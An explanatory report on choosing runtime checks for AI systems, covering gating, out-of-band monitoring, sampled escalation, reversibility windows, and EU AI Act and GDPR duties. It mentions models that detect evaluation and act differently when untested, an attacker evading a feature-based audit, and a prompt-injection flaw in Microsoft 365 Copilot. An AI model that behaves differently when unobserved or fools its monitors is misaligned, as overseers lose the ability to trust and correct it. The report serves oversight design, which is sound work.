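# Choosing how to check AI systems while they run: gating, out-of-band monitoring and sampled escalation

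## Three ways to check an AI system while it runs

An AI system that issues refunds, screens applications or manages a phone network makes many decisions that take effect without a person looking at each one. A runtime audit examines the system's actual decisions while it runs, and flags or stops those that look wrong. The checker can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier, another AI model or a person. Whoever runs the system has to choose when the check happens and how many decisions it covers. These choices largely determine which harms the audit can prevent and how much it slows the system down.

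AI audits generally take place before deployment, whatever their method, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). In a pre-release test, developers or evaluators run the system on prepared cases and score the results, but the score only describes the system under test conditions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give several reasons why live behaviour may differ. Controlled tests leave out much of what happens in real use. A generative model can also produce different outputs from the same input, so a system that passes a test once may fail it another time. Researchers have also found some models detecting that they were being evaluated, and those models may behave differently when they are not being tested.

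The conditions around a model also change. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that data drifts over time, users change their habits in response to the system's outputs, and systems get used in ways nobody planned for. They also note that the right answer on live cases may arrive late or never, which is mostly not a problem on a test bench. Runtime audits therefore often have to be done without knowing how a decision turned out.

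The vocabulary is not yet settled. At the workshops that informed the NIST report, participants asked how monitoring differs from an audit and whether "continuous" monitoring means literally continuous.

### The critical path

A check delays an action only if it is on the critical path, the chain of steps that must finish before the action takes effect. *Distributed Latency Profiling through Critical Path Tracing*, by Eaton, Stewart and colleagues, gives a small example from software engineering. A program computes for 5 milliseconds, waits 20 for one component, computes for another 8, then waits 2 for a different component, for a total of 35 milliseconds. If both components run at the same time, the total falls to 33. The second component still takes 2 milliseconds, but it is no longer on the critical path because it finishes during the 20-millisecond wait.

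Suppose the 2-millisecond job is a check on an AI system's action. If the check runs after the other work and the action has to wait for it, it adds 2 milliseconds. If it runs alongside the other work and finishes in time, it can still stop the action without adding any delay. If it runs alongside but finishes late, the designer must either make the action wait, which puts the check back on the critical path, or let the action go ahead before the check finishes.

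### One audit, run in two modes

A proposal for mobile networks shows both choices with the same check. As a phone moves, the network has to pass it from one radio cell to the next, which is called a handover. The standard rule comes from 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network specifications. In one common form, the network considers a handover only when the neighbouring cell's signal beats the current cell's by a set margin, so that a brief change in signal doesn't trigger a switch. *Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (Jiang, Huang and Wang, 2026) proposes a network in which a language model makes or supports such decisions and a separate "verification agent" audits every one.

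The audit by Jiang and colleagues examines the model's internal activity. Before deployment, engineers search that activity for features that correlate with a protocol concept, such as "the handover condition holds", and then remove those features to see whether the decisions depend on them. During operation, a short program uses the signal measurements to determine whether the condition holds. The verification agent checks whether the matching features are active and whether the decision follows them. If the condition holds but the features are inactive, the model reached its answer without using the rule, which Jiang and colleagues call a shortcut. If the features are active but the decision contradicts them, they call it a routing failure. In both cases the decision is suspect, though it may still be correct.

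In monitoring mode, the audit runs beside the decision path, and the handover goes ahead at once. The verification agent records a verdict on each decision and tracks the share of suspect ones over a sliding window of the most recent decisions. When that share passes a limit the operator sets, the agent raises an alert. This is out-of-band monitoring, which means checking actions in parallel or afterwards so that the check never delays them. It doesn't stop individual bad handovers, but it warns the operator that a class of decisions has drifted, perhaps before the drift causes visible errors.

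Gating means holding an action until a check has passed it. In this mode, the verification agent runs the same audit before a decision takes effect. If the decision looks suspect, the agent blocks it and the network applies the standard 3GPP rule instead. Jiang and colleagues argue that there is time for this, because the AI functions in question act on a scale of ten milliseconds to one second and the audit reuses activity that the model has already computed. They also call gating safe, since the network always has a standards-compliant decision to fall back on. That is true of handovers, but it makes the network an unusually easy place to use a gate. An AI agent about to email a customer or delete a file usually has no standard rule to fall back on, so the gate can only block the action or pass the case to someone else.

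This architecture is still a proposal. The case study tested the signal used in the audit, with a small language model (Qwen3-0.6B) and questions built from recorded 4G signalling. Removing the 58 features linked to handovers cut the model's accuracy on handover tasks from 96% to 0%, and on other tasks by 8.5 points. Removing 58 random features changed accuracy by less than 2 points. The model therefore seems to use the handover features to make handover decisions, as the audit requires. But the study did not run either mode in a live network, and Jiang and colleagues say the overhead of gating on a real platform is unmeasured. No one yet knows how often real traffic would produce suspect decisions, or how many of those would be wrong. The model also answered only 59.2% of all the held-out tasks correctly, far too few for an operator to put it in charge.

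The choice between the two modes long predates language models. In network security, InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* distinguishes inline sensors, which can block an attack because traffic must pass through them, from passive sensors, which monitor a copy of the traffic. Developers of AI agents now make the same choice through a software setting. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* recommends a blocking check when starting the main agent is too costly or risky, and a parallel check when speed matters more than the work wasted on a request that later fails the check.

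### What sampling would look like

Gating and out-of-band monitoring both check every action. Sampled escalation checks only a share of actions, then checks more of them, or checks them more thoroughly, after a suspicious finding.

A phone network shows the appeal of sampled escalation. *Through the Telco Lens* (Kalntis, Suárez-Varela and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 1.7 billion handovers a day at one European operator with about 40 million users, or close to 20,000 a second on average. If an AI function made all those decisions and the operator audited a random one in a thousand, the operator would make about 1.7 million checks a day. If the share of suspect decisions in one district then rose above the limit, the operator could audit one in ten there, or all of them, and send some to an engineer. The audit rate would drop back after the share had stayed below the limit for a while.

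A sample like this is good for estimating how often something goes wrong, but it misses most individual cases. If one handover in 100,000 were harmful, there would be 17,000 harmful handovers a day. The sample would contain about 17 of them, and the rest would go unexamined.

Sampling also makes most sense when a check takes a lot of compute. Jiang and colleagues describe a per-decision audit that they say takes little, so there may be little reason to run it on only a sample. The test that removes features and checks how the decisions change takes more. They suggest repeating it on a sample of recent traffic to catch an attacker who has learned to keep the expected features active while the model's decisions depend on something else. Nobody has measured how much harder this would make an attack.

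### Two questions and four combinations

The names of the three regimes combine two separate questions: whether the action waits for the check, and whether the check covers every action. Any combination of answers is possible.

| | The check covers every action | The check covers a share of actions |
|---|---|---|
| The action waits | Full gate: each AI handover decision needs a pass before it takes effect | Sampled gate: a random share of decisions needs a pass, and the rest go straight through |
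| The action does not wait | Full monitoring: the audit records a verdict on each decision while the handover goes ahead | Sampled monitoring: the audit examines a random share, in parallel or afterwards |

Gating usually means the full gate, and out-of-band monitoring can be full or sampled. Sampled escalation is better thought of as a rule for moving between cells of the table. It starts in the right-hand (sampled) column, and a bad finding moves it left (checking everything), up (holding actions), or both.

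People often forget the sampled gate, probably because they associate sampling with reading logs afterwards. A company whose AI agent issues small refunds could hold one refund in fifty, at random, until a person approves it. If a held refund is wrong, the company never pays it, which no later review can guarantee. The company can also use the held cases to estimate how often the agent errs. But one customer in fifty has to wait, and most of the bad refunds still go out. Holding every refund above £500 would instead be a full gate on one action class, a group of actions similar enough in risk to be checked the same way.

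*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes events that software only observes from operations that it holds while a monitor reaches a verdict. A verdict that arrives after an operation is released can support a repair or a later block, but it cannot prevent effects that have already happened. A system may also see an action without being able to stop it, as when it receives progress updates from a remote agent it doesn't control. An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, describes this gap as the difference between evidence and intervention. It claims that most enterprise AI deployments can log what happened but can't interrupt what is about to happen, though it offers no survey to support this.

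One system can also use several regimes at once. In *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, Sharma (2026), an engineer at Ericsson, proposes grading the check by how critical each decision is, from a plain log entry up to agreement among several validators. For the controller with the tightest time limits, the design quickly compares each decision with preset bounds before the action and looks for odd patterns afterwards. A decision outside the bounds goes to a slower controller for full evaluation. This is escalation, passing a case to a slower and more capable check. Sharma concedes that the fast version gives less protection, and the framework has not yet been tested empirically.

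### How checks fail

The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that a check passes. In Sharma's worked example, an AI function proposes switching off an idle cell that provides the only emergency coverage in its area, and a validator that checks only traffic load approves the shutdown. If a check approved three in ten such shutdowns, its miss rate would be 30%.

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that a check flags or blocks. A gate that sends 1 in 100 sound handover decisions back to the standard rule has a false alarm rate of 1%, which at 1.7 billion handovers a day is about 17 million false alarms. Jiang and colleagues note that with each false alarm under gating, the network loses whatever the AI would have gained on that decision, while under monitoring someone spends time investigating. Their audit flags suspect reasoning, so it can flag a decision that is harmless.

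Detection delay is the time from an action taking effect to someone or something responding to it. If a faulty function starts misdirecting phones at 14:00 and an engineer switches it off at 14:20, the delay for the first bad handover is twenty minutes, and the network has made more than 23 million handovers in that time. How much the delay matters depends on the reversibility window, the time within which someone can undo the action before the harm grows. An action that a gate stops has no detection delay because it never takes effect.

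Checks also break, time out or lose their connection. A system fails closed if it then refuses the action, and fails open if it lets the action go ahead unchecked. If the audit went down, a phone network that fails closed would use the 3GPP rule for every handover, and one that fails open would use the AI's choice unchecked. For sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI's guide recommends failing closed when a review times out. A system will do one or the other even if nobody has chosen which, and the ISACA article warns that a control layer becomes a new point of failure if its behaviour in these cases is undefined.

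### The order of the task

The person choosing a regime should first sort the system's actions, because a single AI agent may both look up an order and cancel it, and these actions don't need the same checks. They should then find the legal minimum for each class of action, since the law may require a check or a human decision whatever the trade-offs. Third, they should calculate which of the remaining regimes leads to the smallest total loss, counting delay, false alarms and missed harm. Engineers can then build the regime and test it with cases whose right answer they already know. For example, Jiang and colleagues suggest training one AI function to cheat and building another to follow the rule, then counting how often the audit tells them apart.

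## Sorting actions by harm, reversibility and speed

Sorting starts with a list of everything the AI system can do. The list should be based on the system's actual permissions, which can differ from those in its documentation. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, mention a policy that allows an agent only to read data while its login also lets it write. Under their draft framework, a financial firm states which kinds of action each agent may take and which are forbidden, then tests whether the software blocks the forbidden ones.

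A team of agents needs its own inventory. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, another that constructs a transaction and a third that submits it. Separate lists for each agent would miss that the three can make a payment together, since none can make one alone. Some systems also pick up new tools while they run, so their inventories are never quite complete. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a scheme for labelling agents' actions by how well someone can undo them. Any action that nobody has classified yet goes in the riskiest class.

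### Why the unit is the action class

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service assistant that answers simple questions and decides on credit in the same conversation. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions and makes 20 credit decisions a day. If the company holds everything the assistant does until a person approves it, staff have to review 1,020 items a day, and customers have to wait even for simple answers, such as when the shop opens. If the company holds nothing, bad credit decisions take effect before anyone sees them. If it holds only the credit decisions, staff have to review just 20 items a day.

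Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, recommend heavier monitoring for riskier deployments. They contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. Setting one level of monitoring per agent works when each agent has one job, but Besanson's assistant has two jobs, so any single level would be wrong for one of them.

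Sorting systems by how independently they work doesn't solve the problem either. Hsu and colleagues point out that, going by actions alone, an unsupervised agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. They add that access to sensitive data can make reading much riskier.

The name of a tool is also a poor guide to its class. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns a risk tier to each call, meaning the tool together with its inputs. Deleting the records that match a filter is a different action from deleting all of them, even if the same command does both. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses a quick keyword sort to classify 968 tools. It puts 920 in the low-risk tier because they only read or search, 27 in the middle tier and 21 in the top tier, including tools that send email, delete accounts or run system commands.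 That leaves only 48 tools that need a closer look. But the sort puts "run-code" in the middle tier and "python_exec" in the top tier, though their names suggest that both run program code.

The risk of an action can also depend on what came before it. Visiting a web page is usually harmless, but an agent that has just read a confidential file could leak its contents through the address it visits. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, once an agent has read data in a session, the riskiest class includes any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested this rule on recorded runs. In all 29 runs where an attack succeeded and they could identify the action responsible, the rule would have required approval for that action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only separates reading from writing. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval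 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. The rule would have caught the 11 additional attacks only because it treats web visits as a possible leak, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

A framework for comparing the classes comes from Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report of September 2025 whose authors work in universities, companies and civil society. It uses three factors to decide how much real-time checking an agent needs. Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct the failure afterwards, and affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. These are the report's own examples, slightly shortened:

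| Factor | More checking | Less checking |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Accessing sensitive personal or financial data; creating legal liability through communications; working in a regulated high-risk field; affecting someone's health or safety; altering critical code | Writing bios, résumés or websites; scheduling; summarising |
| Reversibility | Starting financial transactions; deleting or overwriting data; sending communications | Working in a sandbox (an isolated environment) or a test environment; acting through outside services that allow reversal under some conditions |
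| Affordances | Choosing and combining tools freely; remembering across sessions; extended reasoning and planning | Using preset tools and workflows; having only episodic memory |

Stakes and reversibility mostly describe the action, while affordances describe the agent. A calendar entry may therefore need less checking when the agent follows a fixed workflow than when it chooses its own tools.

The factors can also conflict. Emailing a meeting summary to the participants is low-stakes, but the agent can't take the email back. Someone therefore has to judge harm and reversibility separately.

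The reversibility row is the least satisfactory part of the framework, because reversibility depends so much on the setting. Deleting data is irreversible without a backup but may be easy to undo with one. If an outside service allows cancellation "under some conditions", an action taken through it is reversible only while those conditions hold. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a method for screening agents' actions, gives such an action credit for reversibility only while a stated limit, often a time limit, still holds.

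### The reversibility window

A check that runs after an action can prevent lasting harm only if detection and repair together take less time than the reversibility window. This is Besanson's term for the time someone has to undo the action before the consequences get worse. If an alert takes 20 minutes to reach an engineer and the repair takes another 15, the window must be longer than 35 minutes.

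Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever carries out the undo must be able to do it without another person's help, and outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The window for an undo closes when any one of these stops being true. After that, people can only compensate for the action, for example with a refund or an apology.

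Hsu and colleagues class the release of a wire transfer as irreversible, but a trade that the firm can still cancel as partially reversible. The window therefore ends when the bank releases the money. If a company's payments go out at 17:00 each day, a payment entered at 14:00 has a window of three hours, and one entered at 16:55 has five minutes. A payment that goes out instantly has no window. After the release, the company can ask for the money back, but getting it depends on other people. The real times should come from the company's agreement with its bank.

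**A sent email** can't be undone once it arrives. Waghmare and Sufi treat any message meant for outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because the recipients may already have read it. Any review therefore has to happen before delivery. If the mail system holds outgoing messages for 30 seconds, that is enough time for an automatic check but hardly enough for a person.

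The time available to undo a deletion can be much shorter than the time the backup lasts. Suppose a company keeps backups for 30 days, but every night at 02:00 a program closes any account that has no customer record. If an agent deletes a record at 10:00, the company has 16 hours to restore it before the program closes the account.

Restoring data can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that an agent had edited and a colleague had then changed. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's changes in all eight cases. A method that removed only the agent's edit preserved the colleague's work when the two had edited different paragraphs. When they had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

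**A code change on a branch.** A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and it normally doesn't affect the running product until someone merges it into the main code. Hsu and colleagues call a request to merge reversible, the merge itself semi-reversible, and putting the code into production irreversible. The window for catching a bad change lasts until someone merges the branch or builds on it, which may be hours or days. It is much shorter if the repository is public or if saving a change automatically starts another process.

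Undoing a code change can go wrong even on a branch. Waghmare and Sufi found that a standard undo command worked on an ordinary commit (a saved set of changes). But once a colleague had added a commit on top, the same kind of undo removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The tests were small, with two files per scenario, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often. Anyone who relies on an undo should test it first, including when someone else has kept working.

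The window varies from case to case, so the estimate for a class of actions should be close to the shortest window likely to occur. For example, an average of two hours is little help with a payment entered five minutes before release.

When a person has to respond, the time they take to get to the case counts too. If it exceeds the reversibility window, Besanson's options are to add reviewers, escalate earlier, block the action or refuse it by default. In a worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the system refuses it if nobody answers. Besanson also calls these 600 seconds a reversibility window, but they are the company's limit on how long it holds an order before sending it. The time the company has to cancel an order after sending it is a different number, which it would have to get from the supplier.

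### Which controls belong before the action

A short window is a reason to check before the action, but some requirements don't work as a check at that point. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, describes a method for turning broad governance standards into specific controls. A requirement is a strong candidate for a control before the action only if it meets four conditions:

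- The event is visible in advance. Software can see what is about to happen and has the information it needs to judge it.
- The rule is determinate, so that applying it takes little interpretation.
- The interruption is tolerable. The work can wait as long as the check takes.
- Later review would be too late to prevent the harm.

The third condition concerns speed. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a system that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds. That may be enough time for a quick automatic rule, but not for a person to review the payment. A purchase order can often wait until the afternoon for review.

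Koch applies the method to an AI agent that compares suppliers' quotes and drafts purchase orders. One requirement, that a human approve purchases above €5,000, meets all four conditions. The amount is in the order before it goes out, and the threshold needs no interpretation. The company can usually wait for approval, and it may be too late to withdraw once the supplier has accepted the order. The rule only determines which purchases need approval, and a person still has to judge whether each of them is sensible.

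Another requirement is that supplier rankings remain fair, explainable and contestable. Koch rates this as a poor candidate because "fair and contestable" is too open-ended for a fixed check. It also fits the other conditions poorly. Software can access a ranking before anyone uses it, but unfairness may only show up as a pattern across many rankings. A short delay would do no harm but would achieve little, since a reviewer can still correct a ranking until the company signs a contract. Koch instead assigns the requirement to the design of the ranking method, regular audits and human review of exceptions.

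The company could replace the requirement with one a program can check, such as blocking any ranking that lacks a written explanation. That would establish that an explanation exists, but not that it is true or that the ranking is fair. Koch warns against controls that narrow a broad requirement into a misleading rule of thumb.

Koch presents the conditions as heuristics and hasn't tested them in real deployments. They also leave some cases hard to sort, such as an email that rejects a customer's complaint. The email may do harm and can't be unsent, but no simple rule separates a good rejection from a bad one. By default, Koch would pass ambiguous or high-impact decisions like this to a person. That person still checks the action before it happens, but the review is slow and expensive.

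### Restricting or watching

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that organisations should monitor an agent while it acts as well as limit what it can do through sandboxes and narrow permissions. They consider it reasonable to object that limits should replace monitoring, and they agree that limits matter. But they reply that relying on limits alone assumes someone can predict the failures, whereas monitoring is meant for failures nobody predicted.

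The reply is only partly right, because removing a permission also prevents unforeseen failures that would have needed it. An agent that can't send email can't leak data by email, whatever goes wrong inside it. But restrictions can't prevent harm done with the permissions that remain, and a useful agent needs quite a few. Srikumar and Nguyen mention a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that let an attacker email it instructions to pass on a user's sensitive files. Reading email and opening files are much of what such an assistant is for, so removing either permission would have made it far less useful.

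This remaining area is probably growing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or making financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. But monitoring alone is also a weak defence. They describe an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. Koch argues that runtime checks usually can't make an agent safe if it has broad access it doesn't need.

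It therefore makes sense to restrict what the agent can do first, then choose how to check the actions that remain. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, likewise advises organisations to limit an agent's reach early. The organisation should remove permission for any action the system doesn't need and narrow the permission if it needs only part of an action, such as payments to suppliers on an approved list. Koch notes that a list like this is far easier to enforce when the agent has only procurement tools and limited logins.

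The next step is to make the remaining actions easier to undo. An agent can draft a message instead of sending it, a payment can go into a queue before release, and software can save a copy of a file before the agent changes it. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a change moves into a lower risk class only if the software confirms beforehand that it has saved a copy. If saving fails, the change stays in its original class.

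Saved copies may not reduce checking by much. In the recorded runs that Waghmare and Sufi examined, they would have cut approval requests in harmless runs from 1,904 to 1,903, because only one harmless action met the conditions. A delay or a narrower permission might do more, but that study didn't test either.

### Three action classes

Suppose a company uses AI agents to pay suppliers, write software and summarise internal meetings. Before choosing how to check them, it changes how they work. The payment agent can only pay accounts on an approved list, and payments entered after 16:00 go out the next day, so every payment waits at least an hour before the 17:00 release. The coding agent works on branches in a private repository, without permission to merge. The meeting agent saves its summaries in a folder for the participants instead of emailing them, and the company keeps the transcripts.

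The table shows the three classes after these changes. The times are assumptions for this example. The last row is provisional, since the law may require more and the company hasn't yet compared costs.

| | Supplier payment | Code change on a branch | Meeting summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely harm | Money goes to the wrong supplier, or in the wrong amount | Someone later merges faulty or insecure code | Someone acts on a wrong decision or deadline |
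| Stakes | High | Low until the merge, then possibly high | Usually low |
| Reversibility window | At least one hour before release, none afterwards | Until someone merges or builds on the change; assume one day | Until someone acts on the summary; assume half a day |
| How long the action can wait | Until 17:00 at no cost, and usually until the next day | A few seconds, because the agent saves changes often and builds on them | About an hour |
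| Is the event visible in advance? | Yes: supplier, account and amount | Yes: the changed code | Yes: the text, with the transcript to compare |
| Is the rule determinate? | Yes for the approved list and the amount; no for whether the invoice is genuine | Partly: tests can find some errors, but judging the design takes a person | No: judging whether a summary is faithful takes interpretation |
| Is the interruption tolerable? | Yes | Only for a quick automatic check; a longer one can wait until the merge | Yes, but it gains little |
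| Would later review be too late? | Yes, after release | No, if it happens before the merge | Usually not |
| Provisional choice | Check before release | Check in parallel, and again before the merge | Check afterwards, perhaps only a share |

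## What laws already require before, during and after an action

The law limits the choice of regime for some classes of action. A lender can't review only a sample of cases if the law requires a person to confirm every one. Most legal duties require logs, monitoring or effective oversight, but leave the timing of the checks to whoever runs the system.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

Most of the AI Act's duties on runtime checks apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants and identifying people from their faces. Annex I covers AI systems that serve as safety components of products regulated by the laws it lists, such as those on medical devices. The law firm Arthur Cox concludes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that adding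 a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The guidelines, published as a draft in May 2026, are not binding, and separate guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk duties are still to come.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, and a year later to the products in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

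The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it. The table is based on *Article 12* on logs, *Article 14* on human oversight, *Article 26* on deployers and *Article 72* on monitoring by providers, as they appear in the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

| Duty | When the check happens | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
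| Two people confirm a remote biometric identification (Article 14(5)) | Before the deployer acts on it | 2 December 2027 |
| A court or other authority approves a police search of recorded material for a suspect (Article 26(10)) | Before the search, or within 48 hours | 2 December 2027 |
| People can oversee, override and stop the system (Article 14(1) to (4)) | During use, with no regime named | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
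| The system logs relevant events automatically (Article 12) | During use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| The deployer monitors the system, suspends it if it presents a risk, and keeps the logs (Article 26(5) and (6)) | During and after use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| The provider collects and analyses performance data (Article 72) | Throughout the system's life | Formally 2 August 2026, in practice probably the same dates |

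Article 72, in the last row, is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, so the general date in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* applies to it. But its purpose is to show that high-risk systems meet requirements that don't apply yet, so a provider would have little to measure against before December 2027.

If a provider put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, the Omnibus exempts that type and model until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment doesn't define a significant change, so a deployer shouldn't count on the exemption lasting if the provider replaces the system's underlying model every few months.

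It can also be hard to tell whether a system is high-risk. Annex III covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, which could include parts of a phone network. Under the Omnibus, a system that only optimises performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An AI function that picks radio cells to improve the signal would probably not be a safety component, but one that can switch off the only cell providing emergency coverage, as in Sharma's example, probably would be.

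### One gate and one late check

The clearest gate in the Act is the two-person rule. Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face with a list of banned fans (and that data protection law allows the stadium to use such a system). The match can appear on a screen at once, but under Article 14(5) the stewards can't turn the visitor away until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. One of them can be the person operating the system, and they can work for different organisations, according to recital 73 (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm). The logs must identify who verified the match.

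The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception because remote identification is especially useful in these fields.

The Act treats recorded footage differently. When police use a biometric system to search it for a particular suspect, Article 26(10) requires them to request authorisation either beforehand or without undue delay and within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. Police don't need authorisation when they use the system to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence.

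This check can therefore come after the action, but only with a deadline and a prescribed way to undo the action. Deleting data can't undo an arrest, so the same article bars police from relying solely on the system's output to make a decision that harms someone's legal position. The authorisation covers the use of the system as a whole, so it isn't a check on whether each match is right.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* explains that police need authorisation before using live identification in public places, except in urgent cases. In those cases they can start first, but Article 5 of the EU AI Act requires them to request authorisation within 24 hours. These rules have applied since 2 February 2025.

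### Logging, monitoring and the power to stop

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events that help identify risks and monitor its operation. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Neither duty requires anyone to review every entry, so a deployer could check only a share of decisions. Logging only a share would be unwise, because nobody knows in advance which events will matter.

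Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. To suspend the system, someone has to notice the problem and be able to switch the system off. An organisation that can log what happened but can't interrupt anything, the gap that ISACA describes, would struggle to comply. The Act sets no time limit for detecting a problem. Banks and other financial firms with their own governance rules meet the monitoring duty by following those rules.

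Article 72 requires providers to gather performance data from deployers or other sources, and to cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

### Does effective oversight mean checking every action?

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to notice anomalies, override or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The article doesn't mention gating, parallel monitoring or sampling.

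In *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a Commission forum, Henri Sirkkavaara argues that each consequential action by an AI agent needs a decision to allow it, deny it or send it to a person. His example is an agent that can read, export and delete data, where each action looks harmless alone but together they can amount to theft. Sirkkavaara promotes his own open-source tool for making such decisions, so he has an interest in this reading. Another forum member, Remy Wehrung, replied that someone should first have to justify giving the agent all three permissions, and pointed out that regulators don't make banks review every employee's keystrokes in real time. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction, then send a small fraction to people.

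The wording of Article 14 gives little support to a general duty to gate. The article requires oversight to be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The two-person rule comes "in addition" to the general measures, which would be odd if those already required approval for each action. But an overseer can't override or reverse a payment that has irrevocably left the account. It is therefore safer to read the article as requiring a check before irreversible, high-stakes actions. Monitoring may be enough for actions that someone can undo in time.

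No court has had to decide this, because the duty doesn't apply yet. Software can't settle it either. Besanson, whose framework turns legal duties into runtime checks, cautions that an audit can show whether a system follows its declared rules, but not whether those rules capture what a regulator meant.

### Decisions about people under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018, and the Omnibus leaves it in force alongside the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

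A company can still fully automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

This leaves two main ways to organise the check. A person can make or genuinely review each decision before it takes effect, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply. Or the system can decide alone under one of the exceptions, and a person reviews the decision afterwards if the applicant asks. A sampled gate wouldn't meet the first option, because if a lender's staff review one refusal in fifty before it goes out, the other 49 are still solely automated.

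The reviewer must also have real influence. In guidelines adopted in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their part little more than symbolic.

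A reviewer at the end of the process may come too late to prevent an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when deciding on loans. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The ruling therefore still applies when a bank employee makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score.

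A lender that wants to rely on human review should be able to show what reviewers see, how long they spend on each case and how often they disagree with the system's recommendation. If no reviewer has ever changed an outcome, the lender will find it hard to prove that reviewers can, even though a low rate of disagreement could just mean that the system is good. Whether people can review cases carefully at high volume is a separate, practical question.

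If a person genuinely makes the decision to refuse a loan, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, but the credit-scoring system is still high-risk under the AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use Article 22's contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. Anyone relying on that exception should check whether the proposal has become law.

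### Stock trading: a gate with monitoring behind it

Trading firms have used fast automated systems for much longer than companies have used AI agents, and their regulators do specify when checks must happen. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. Surveillance staff must receive reports immediately after trades.

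The failure at Knight Capital, a large US broker, shows what can happen without an effective gate. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician failed to install new software on one of eight servers that sent customers' orders to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, incoming orders triggered old, unused code on that server. The code kept sending new orders because it could no longer detect that the customers' original orders had been filled.

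While processing 212 small customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. This left the firm with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of unintended short positions (shares it had sold without owning them). Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. During the incident, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because those servers then ran the old code too.

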